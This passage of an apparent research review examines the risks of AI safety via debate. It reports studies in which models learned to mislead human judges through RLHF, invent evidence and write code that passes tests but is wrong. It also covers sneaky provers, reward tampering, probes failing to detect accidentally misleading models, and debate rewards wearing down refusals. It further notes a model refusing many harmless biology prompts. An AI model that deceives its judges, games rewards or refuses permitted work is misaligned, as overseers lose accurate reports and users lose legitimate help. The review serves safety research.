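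The experiment achieved most of its aims. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people working under a time limit became better at judging its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the verifiers. After the first round, no attacker learned within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier that had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier a tenth of that size remained vulnerable for longer.

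A small pilot study suggested that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as the rounds went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that its design had flaws. If the result holds, it is troubling, because the prover had trained only against a small model and had never been rewarded for fooling a person.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" presents the sneaky prover as a useful product of the training, since it could write subtly flawed solutions for training models to find errors. This is a legitimate defensive use, similar to a security team writing its own test attacks. But the two roles share one set of weights, so anyone who has the helpful prover can run the sneaky one with the right prompt.

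This method also requires trainers to know which solutions are wrong so that they can reward them. That is easy in school mathematics and much harder in politics or on an open scientific question. Self-play debate avoids this requirement because it rewards winning, regardless of which side is right.

### Misleading people without being told to

The 2018 reply assumes that a model is less likely to learn deception if nobody explicitly asks for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested ordinary feedback training, in which the model has no opponent and no false answer to defend. They trained small models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and write short programs. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience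 judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run the code.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two rewards. One predicted how people had judged answers and arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate research, and the other predicted the preferences of users on a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, after finding that people mostly relied on simple tests.

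Training made people more likely to approve the models' work, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely improved its correctness. People also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments from debate research | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

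The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence, and to keep its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote, none of which the model had seen. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in the reward. However, the models were small, the judges were hurried, and the programming reward was unusually easy to satisfy.

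The reading model began by imitating answers and arguments that Michael and colleagues had collected in their debate research. Examples from an experiment that trained no model can therefore later be used to train one. This reuse does not show that debate data caused the problem, since the general chatbot preferences produced a similar increase and the programming model had no debate data.

Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The smaller verifiers' weaknesses allowed the team to keep training until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct, although no one had asked it for wrong answers. This generally took longer as the verifiers learned from these failures.

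Together these experiments weaken the 2018 reply. A developer using ordinary feedback can also claim not to be training for deception, but the model can still learn to mislead. In an open debate, the protection against this comes from the opponent.

The roles in a debate can also undermine that protection. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had no assigned false answer, but its rewards still pushed it to dispute correct solutions. Open debate in the 2018 sense requires that a debater be rewarded at least as much for agreeing with a correct opponent as for inventing an objection.

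Buhl and colleagues require that honesty be the best strategy for both debaters and that models with realistic computing power be able to reach that strategy during training. Before reaching it, models may well try lies that work. Michael and colleagues want training to explore widely enough for models to find their own lies and learn to refute them. So even a successful open debate may teach a model a lot about deception, though it would also teach the model that deception loses.

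### Whether the habit spreads

The experiments in this section don't settle whether a model that practises defending falsehoods when assigned to do so also becomes less honest elsewhere. Michael and colleagues and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did not change any debater's weights. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of mathematics problems and say they did not study other domains. Wen and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of task they had trained them on.

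In the work on sneaky provers, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may be because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. If so, training in one role affected the other despite the different prompts. This is only a small hint, because a drop in mathematical accuracy does not show a general tendency to deceive.

Research on other kinds of narrow training gives more reason for concern. According to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' summary, Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) showed that models can go from exploiting a faulty reward in simple ways, such as flattery, to altering the process that rewards them. Bad behaviour can therefore extend beyond what training rewarded. However, Wen and colleagues point out that the study used rewards designed to be exploitable, so the result doesn't show how often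 this happens in normal training. The study also didn't involve debaters.

Assigning a model to defend a false answer may be less likely to have this effect, because the model is doing what the experimenter asked. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were supposed to give correct answers and learned to mislead anyway, which seems a worse lesson to generalise from. This is only a conjecture, and the distinction might not hold after long training in which the same network argues both sides.

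Whether a model was deliberately trained to mislead or learned to by accident may also matter for detection. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, on a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary feedback. It did little better than guessing. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. Good results on deliberately dishonest debaters might therefore make developers overconfident about detecting models that became misleading by accident.

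A direct test would start with three copies of one model. Researchers would train one in assigned debates, where it would defend false answers half the time, another in open debates, and the third on the same questions with rewards for correctness. They would then ask all three ordinary questions, with no judge or opponent in the prompt, and compare how often each made claims it had shown elsewhere it could recognize as false. Including the open debater would help separate the effect of being assigned a side from the effect of competing to persuade a judge.

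## Whether debating skill carries over to persuading the public

A model that has learned to convince a judge might also be good at convincing voters, customers or fraud victims. If so, anyone who could prompt the trained debater freely could misuse it just by giving it a new audience and a new position to defend.

Debate research adds to this danger only if three things are true:

1. The skill transfers from judges to ordinary people, who often have opinions of their own and no duty to reach the right answer.
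2. It works without an opponent, since someone running a scam won't invite one.
3. It exceeds what general-purpose models can already do with a suitable prompt.

These conditions are inferred from what a malicious user would gain by having a debater. No study has tested all three, but there is now good evidence about how persuasive general-purpose models are.

### How persuasive general-purpose models already are

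*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 live debates with 900 Americans recruited online. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. The debates had timed stages for opening statements, rebuttals and conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

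These debates had no judge. The researchers measured the opinions of participants who were themselves arguing the other side, which probably made them harder to persuade. In most conditions, participants moved slightly towards the side they had to argue. The exception was when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal information about them.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human without that information (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that when GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. When GPT-4 had no personal information, the odds were an estimated 21.9% higher than with a human, which was not statistically significant. The article originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive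 with personal information than without it, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error and gave a corrected *p*-value of 0.07. The study therefore can't show how much of GPT-4's success came from tailoring its arguments.

Newer models have done better against much stronger human competition. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

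The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

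| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was measured within a single experiment. Its lead over the debaters before coaching, measured the same way, was 6.0 points. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance, no individual human persuader's estimated effect was above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

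The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers had to type and could not paste in prepared text, which may have disadvantaged them. Giving part of a small windfall to a well-known charity is very different from handing savings to a fraudster, so the result is weak evidence of how well the same model would do at fraud.

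These results make the third condition harder to meet. If a prompted general-purpose model already persuades people better than world champion debaters, a debate-trained model would have to be more persuasive than that model to give a malicious user anything new.

### Volume, accuracy and the habits that debate rewards

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to how much information it provides. The debaters took around 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the debaters' length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

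The restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect a difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

This is good evidence, though it doesn't settle how the persuasion works. The researchers changed speed and length together, and did not randomly vary the number of claims on its own. They note that a longer list of claims could persuade because each claim adds something, because one of them happens to suit the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

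The earlier experiment fits this explanation fairly well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents, and without personal information it had no clear advantage over them. Its writing style hardly changed when it had this information. The researchers suspect that it raised different issues, which would be a way of persuading that doesn't depend on writing more.

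Persuasion did not depend on accuracy in the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate, so AI persuasion does not always involve more false information than human persuasion does. But participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

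Debate training could move a model either towards or away from this style. Many debates have strict word limits, which force a debater to find the one fact that matters most. That skill is useful in front of a careful judge, but it isn't what gave the AI its lead over the human experts. Without a limit, training might reward volume, as it did for the critics in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. If the same habit worked on the public, the limits that protect the judge would also make the trained model less useful for mass persuasion, but nobody has tested whether they do.

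### Whether success with judges means success with everyone else

Human debaters offer an indirect test of whether debating skill transfers. The elite debaters studied by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged almost nine years of competitive experience. They changed attitudes by 3.6 points more than random online workers, but only 1.1 points more than people who had done well in the persuasion tournament, even though the debaters also had more time to prepare and a choice of issues. Competitive debating experience may therefore help a little in persuading the public, but it seems to add little beyond what selecting for natural talent can achieve in a few weeks.

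Coaching did not help much either. The researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The comparison with training a model is limited, because a model might learn much more from training than a person does from eight hours of coaching, especially as it can produce long messages instantly.

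DeepDebater, described in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, is the most direct attempt to build an AI that wins formal debates. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) built it for American competitive policy debate, in which school and college teams argue for and against a plan before a specialist judge. The system consists of several copies of GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts. They search more than 3 million pieces of evidence from past tournaments, draft arguments and criticise each other's drafts until they have a full set of speeches. DeepDebater has no role in supervising other models, and its developers did not train a debater with verdicts as rewards.

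Five experienced debate coaches compared three arguments from DeepDebater with three human-written ones, without knowing which was which. They rated DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality, against 3.65 for the human ones, and also scored them higher for factual accuracy. An AI judge (Gemini) gave DeepDebater the win in 17 of 20 simulated rounds (85%) against human-written cases.

The samples are so small that, by a standard calculation, 17 wins in 20 rounds are compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 62% and 97%. Roush and colleagues also had Claude and GPT-4.1 judge the same rounds and report win rates of 80% and 83%, although 20 single verdicts cannot produce a rate of 83%. They do not claim statistical significance, and they acknowledge that an AI judge may favour a familiar style. Policy debate has its own conventions, including very fast speeches and arguments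 about the rules themselves, and a system that has mastered these may not appeal to anyone outside the activity. Roush and colleagues warn that expert judges' preferences may not match what persuades laypeople. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, although its title includes the word "superpersuasive".

Roush and colleagues nevertheless warn that someone could use a similar system to tailor manipulation to individuals using their personal profiles, flood online forums with well-sourced arguments that create a false impression of consensus, or write scripts for scams, impersonation and harassment. They also mention the danger to minors and other vulnerable people, and the possibility that a system built to win will learn manipulative shortcuts. They note that debate rewards strategy under time pressure, which does not always favour the truth.

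They also released all the code, along with transcripts, audio and video, and encouraged readers to run the system on their own computers. A round without audio or video cost between $1 and $3 in August 2025. The release probably adds little raw persuasive ability, because the underlying model was already public. But it does provide a working process for finding evidence and answering objections, which a campaign could adapt faster than it could build its own. The system's evidence collection ends in 2022 and focuses on US policy, so a campaign would still need to supply newer material.

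So far, studies have shown only that trained debaters' skill carries over from one AI judge to another. Arnesen and colleagues used two closely related models as judges, and an ordinary person with political opinions is a very different audience. Carro and colleagues found that models argue better for their usual view and say this matters for how AI persuades its users, but their judge was also an AI model.

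Evidence from human debaters suggests that this finding does not hold for human audiences. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, whether a human opponent agreed with their assigned position made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were. If the finding did hold, it would be mildly reassuring, since a propagandist often needs a model to argue for something it would not normally defend.

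### Persuasion when nobody answers back

The conversations in the newer experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, because the listener can object but no rival points out misleading claims. Participants failed to notice false claims, which suggests that listeners lose much of their protection when there is no rival.

It is hard to predict how well a debate-trained model would persuade the public. It may have learned to avoid claims that an opponent could easily refute, but this caution wouldn't help it persuade someone who can't refute them. Arguments that have survived strong opposition may also hold up well against an ordinary person's doubts. Arnesen and colleagues evaluated their trained debaters only in debates, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

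A malicious developer could also train a model without an opponent, rewarding it directly for changing people's minds. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) estimates that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with participants reporting their opinions afterwards. Advertisers can get similar feedback by comparing how people respond to different messages. Debate training might still be attractive because it can use AI judges instead of paying people, but training a consultant, which has no opponent, can use AI judges too.

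In elections and other public controversies, people often hear from both sides. An AI on each side might partly cancel the other's effect or expose some of its false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that equal access to persuasive AI would still leave power with the companies that supply it, since these companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

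### How the 2021 forecast has held up

Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments the year before, expected persuasion to be easy to train because each attempt is short and a developer only has to ask people whether it convinced them. Checking that an explanation is correct may require an expert. Training on customers' approval could therefore produce models that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody intended to build a persuasive system.

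*Risks from AI persuasion* describes several levels of persuasive ability. At the most extreme level, about half of people come to trust an AI more than any other source, at least for the next few days, even though they know it may be lying and showing them fake evidence. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become technically possible early enough to matter (at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans), with about $100 million of effort beyond general progress. Barnes gave a 30% chance to each of two milder forms, an AI companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner and an assistant that people rely on for advice and allow to filter their news. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up" and thought the overall threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from more familiar failures to align AI.

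One of Barnes's main reasons for doubt now looks weaker. Barnes reasoned in 2021 that there seemed to be no reliable way to change many people's political beliefs through short conversations, and that evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate. The AI persuaders in 2025 and 2026 moved attitudes by about 13 points in a median of 14 minutes. Barnes also guessed that persuasion would depend largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and pretending to belong to the listener's group. Later evidence suggests that factual claims, including false ones, play a larger role than Barnes guessed.

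Barnes was right to be cautious about opinions measured immediately after a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect, although even a small lasting change could matter in a close election if enough people had such conversations.

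Barnes thought repeated contact was much more dangerous, because friends and partners influence people over months or years. The new experiments do not measure this, and they used strangers who had no reason to trust each other. They also do not test the most extreme ability in the forecast, since nobody warned participants that their partner might be lying or measured whether participants came to trust it above other sources. The evidence has therefore weakened the case that short conversations can't change minds, but it does not show that Barnes's more serious scenarios have happened.

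Barnes's account also gives a reason to think debate research could help. Barnes sees the difference in difficulty between training a model to persuade and training it to explain correctly as part of the alignment problem, and recommends building systems that can tell manipulative content from useful information. A good debate opponent does something close to this when it points out a misleading argument. Someone who wanted to protect the public could use such a critic to check other models' output, but a critic that bluffs, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, would only confuse people more.

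### The missing comparison

No known study compares how well a model persuades the public before and after debate training. Arnesen and colleagues made this comparison, but with an AI judge. Salvi and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion on people, but used prompted general-purpose models. The risk that debate training adds is therefore unmeasured. It could be close to zero if the skill only works on judges, or substantial if training against an opponent teaches a model to answer the objections that normally stop people from changing their minds.

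An experiment of realistic size could narrow this down. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the difference between the unrestricted and the restricted AI to within about 1.4 points, using 1,396 conversations with the restricted version. An experiment with a similar number of conversations with a debate-trained model, and a larger number with its base model, could probably detect an added effect of two points. Matching the length and speed of the two models' messages would help show whether the trained model had learned to argue better or just to write more.

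The experiment would itself carry some risk, because it would record which of a trained debater's arguments changed people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because the rest often contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasive model. Salvi and colleagues had made their debate dataset public.

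## Dangerous knowledge in answers and transcripts

Transcripts of debates on weapons or computer intrusion might contain facts that help someone carry out an attack, so they would need protecting even if nobody could learn persuasion from them. The model's answers might contain such facts too, even if nobody saw the debates.

### True answers to harmful questions

Even a model that debate had made completely honest could answer a would-be poisoner's question about doses as correctly as a pharmacist's.

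The model might also know a great deal, since debate isn't supposed to make models weaker. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters playing their best strategies will be "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI", meaning AI trained with no safety measures. They want this because developers are less likely to use a safe method if it performs worse than unsafe ones. They concede that debate training might reduce performance, because playing the game could take more capacity than knowing the answer. They consider this a drawback, though it would slightly reduce the hazard discussed here.

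Debate could also remove some of the accidental protection that comes from models making mistakes. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps and a model describes each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole description is right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it is right 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest gain in accuracy on single questions can make a model much more likely to get a long procedure entirely right.

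Better instructions matter only if poor instructions are what stops people from causing harm. If the main obstacle is getting materials or learning hands-on skills, better instructions will help them much less.

### How far text helps people act

The best evidence on this comes from biology and doesn't involve debate. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, argues that getting all the information assembled in one reply is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

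*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of roughly this comparison. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no guidance on how to do the tasks. One group of 76 could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

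Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to their more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

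Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (*p* = 0.059). The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

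Participants' records suggest where the models' help fell short. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A debate might catch a wrong reagent, but it is unlikely to replace watching someone do the lab work.

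The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. Its models are also old now. Some participants could use Claude Opus 4, for example. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* that Anthropic believes such models were not capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

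Developers describe their own tests of new models in documents called system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". To uplift someone means to raise their chance of completing a task above what it would be with the tools already available to them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the next version, Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons, an assumption the company calls conservative. The company concludes that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and tends to make mistakes that take expertise to catch.

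Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In a defensive exercise, PhD biologists and specialists in using language models worked together on plans to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

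These are opinions from small groups, in tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned on its own product. Outside testers also find the newest models very knowledgeable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the OpenAI model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, excluding questions it refused, while experts score about 22%. But models had already beaten experts on biology tests by the time of the laboratory trial, and the trial still detected little benefit for novices. The 2026 findings are better evidence that models help trained people, who can spot errors and already have laboratory skills.

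### A debate about a lock

A transcript can reveal much more than an answer. Suppose a manufacturer asks whether a new combination lock, with four wheels of ten digits each, is a sound design. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no, and neither answer would help a thief.

Alice argues that a thief who spent two seconds on each of the 10,000 combinations would need more than five hours to try them all. Bob can't win by repeating that the lock is weak, so he says a thief doesn't need to guess all four digits at once. Alice replies that the thief has no way to know when a single digit is right. Bob has to concede or explain how the thief could know, so he says that in this design each wheel turns a little more stiffly at its correct digit. The thief then has to test at most 40 positions, which takes up to 80 seconds. If Alice denies this too, Bob has to tell the judge how to feel the difference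 on a sample lock.

Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a lock is secure. Bob convinces the judge that it isn't, but the transcript now explains how to open it. Bob didn't intend this, but each time Alice challenged him, the easiest way to keep winning was to be more specific.

If both debaters had answered no, as open debate allows, they would have had less to argue about and less reason to go into detail. Assigned debate forces them to disagree. If the lock had been sound, Bob would have proposed ways of opening it and Alice would have explained why each one fails. That transcript would be less dangerous, but a thief could still use it to avoid wasting effort on methods that fail.

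The lock example is invented, but the way the debate narrows comes from the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The debaters continue until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check, even if the judge doesn't understand all the words in it. A judge could therefore settle a debate about a dangerous subject without learning anything they could use, while a reader with the right training could learn a lot from the same transcript.

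Debaters follow a single line of argument, so a dispute over a fifty-step procedure might expose only one step. A large archive of debates could expose most of the procedure. If each debate exposed one step at random, 50 debates would reveal about 64% of the steps on average, and 150 would reveal about 95%. Real disputes would probably cluster on the steps that models find hard, which may well be the steps where a novice most needs help.

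All this is an inference from how debate works. No known study has measured whether debate transcripts contain more usable detail than direct answers to the same questions. They could contain less, because strict word limits leave little room for detail, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge often won by bluffing, which would give someone who stole the transcripts nothing useful. Developers might also hide parts of an answer from the judge.

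### Who sees the details

Human judges are the people most obviously at risk of learning something dangerous. To make verdicts more accurate, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which would expose more people, or giving more weight to people who judge better. On technical subjects, the better judges will often be people who know the field, who are also more able to use what they read.

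Developers would probably use outside workers as well as their own staff to judge debates. Anthropic already hires workers through outside companies to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. If developers collected verdicts on debates in the same way, they would be sending transcripts to people they had never met. Irving and colleagues propose showing some debates to both a person and the model that predicts human verdicts, to check how closely their verdicts match. Human readers would therefore still be needed even after most judging was automatic.

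Using models as judges means fewer people read the transcripts, but dangerous knowledge may still spread through training. A model trained to predict verdicts learns from the transcripts, and so does a new debater that starts by imitating earlier debaters. Judges are usually weaker models than the debaters, and a developer may consider them safe enough to share widely. If a judge model picked up dangerous facts from the debaters, its users might be able to extract them. How much a judge model retains from transcripts is unknown.

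Finally, anyone who obtains the logs, whether an employee, a contractor or an intruder, could learn any dangerous information in them. Keeping logs is normally a safety measure, and Buhl and colleagues would also use them to make sure that questions to their hypothetical research agent stay within its scope, which is limited to AI research. That limit should keep most questions about weapons out of the logs, but a general-purpose model wouldn't have it.

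A stolen transcript is harder to control than a model that people reach through a company's website. The company can block a suspicious request or close an account, but neither measure helps once somebody has copied a transcript. Anthropic's protections for Mythos 5.1 include classifiers that check requests in real time, limits on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. An archive of debates on the same subjects would need comparable security of its own.

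### Finding out what a model can do

People who test models for dangerous abilities want to know the most a model could do to help an attacker. Asking the model directly may not reveal this, since it might refuse or answer carelessly, and the tester might not know what to ask. Having the model compete with another might reveal more.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 give some support to this idea. Reviewers found that the model began with optimistic plans and told users not to worry about practical obstacles, but readily revised the plans when someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors. Scientists at Anthropic also said they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful information.

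A novice might get a better plan from a debate than from questioning the same model alone, because the opponent makes the challenges and the novice doesn't need to know which ones to make. This is conjecture, since the successful challenges came from people with expertise. Another copy of the model may have the same blind spots and accept the same guess about a quantity that an expert would reject. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that debate gave judges little or no advantage on text questions when the debaters had no extra information. But some studies of models that were prompted, but not trained, to debate report more harmful output from debates than from single models.

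Extra detail is useful to a tester. A company that underestimates its model's dangerous abilities may release it with too few safeguards, and a debate that exposed those abilities before release could prevent this. The debate's transcript would be dangerous if it leaked, so the tester must be able to report the result without publishing the evidence.

OpenAI has done this in a test that didn't use debate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They worked in a secure environment, used short, open-ended prompts, and shared no details outside the group. OpenAI published their overall verdict that the model struggled to come up with new threats, but withheld the specific findings because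 they might draw attention to harmful ideas. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

The verdict also suggests that, although an opponent can press a model to explain or correct an idea, debate may not help much if neither debater has the idea in the first place.

### When a debater refuses

Developers train most public models to refuse some dangerous requests, which can conflict with rewarding them for winning debates. In the lock debate, Bob would lose if he refused to explain how a thief could find a single digit, but if the subject were a weapon, the developer might want him to refuse.

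The 2018 debate rules from Irving and colleagues address a similar problem, a debater who says it doesn't know. Judges reward this answer only if the debater successfully argues that its ignorance is justified, and the opponent can defeat it by showing that the question has an answer. If judges treated refusals the same way, the debater willing to reveal more would tend to win. Training would then gradually weaken refusals, and because both debaters in self-play share weights, the change could remain when the model answered ordinary users. No experiment seems to have tested this.

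Developers could tell judges to reward a justified refusal and punish needless detail. But a debater with a weak case could then refuse to explain it by claiming that the explanation would be dangerous. The judge would have to decide whether that claim was true without seeing the explanation. Irving and colleagues point out that debate becomes useless if a debater can always win by admitting ignorance. The same would be true if a debater could always win by refusing.

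In their sketch of a safety argument, Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might deliberately avoid good counterarguments to keep them from humans, so that training never reinforces them. They therefore want evidence that debaters are not passing up rewards. But a model that withholds an argument because the details are dangerous would look much the same from outside. Methods that push debaters to try every winning argument could train them out of sensible refusals, unless the reward already favours refusing. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgments, so it doesn't have to solve this problem.

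Researchers can avoid refusals by using a model without refusal training. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 in several of its biology tests because refusals were lowering the scores. Debates on dangerous subjects might not work without a similar version. Safety would then depend entirely on controlling who could use the model and read the transcripts.

Even without debate training, developers need to keep checking that their models refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them at the same stage. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full public safeguards had refused every request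 throughout. SecureBio's summary doesn't explain the lapse or link it to debate, but the result shows that a new version of a model can fail to refuse requests that its predecessors refused. A developer using debate training would have good reason to run such a test before and after the training.

Refusals also vary within a single model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which covers 542 biology prompts, found that the same model could answer a prompt one day and respond differently on another. Most scores stayed steady from early October to early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. Refusing that many harmless questions would spoil debates on ordinary medical research. If two copies of a model refused at different points in a debate, the judge might favour the copy that kept answering, even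 if the other had the better case.

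## Protocols that show the judge less

A debate would expose fewer people to a dangerous answer if the judge could reach the right verdict after seeing only a small part of it. Irving and colleagues proposed hiding most of an answer from the judge, but to handle long answers rather than dangerous ones. Their example is a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works. The debaters fix their full answers at the start and then reveal short passages. If one debater's answer would have bad consequences, the other can warn the judge about them while most of the text stays hidden.

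This is safe, they add, only "as long as our safety claims are true". The main one is that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is false, a judge who can't read Bob's answer may be unable to tell a sound warning from an invented one, and Alice could win by frightening the judge. The software would also have to display the passages itself, because a debater might misquote them.

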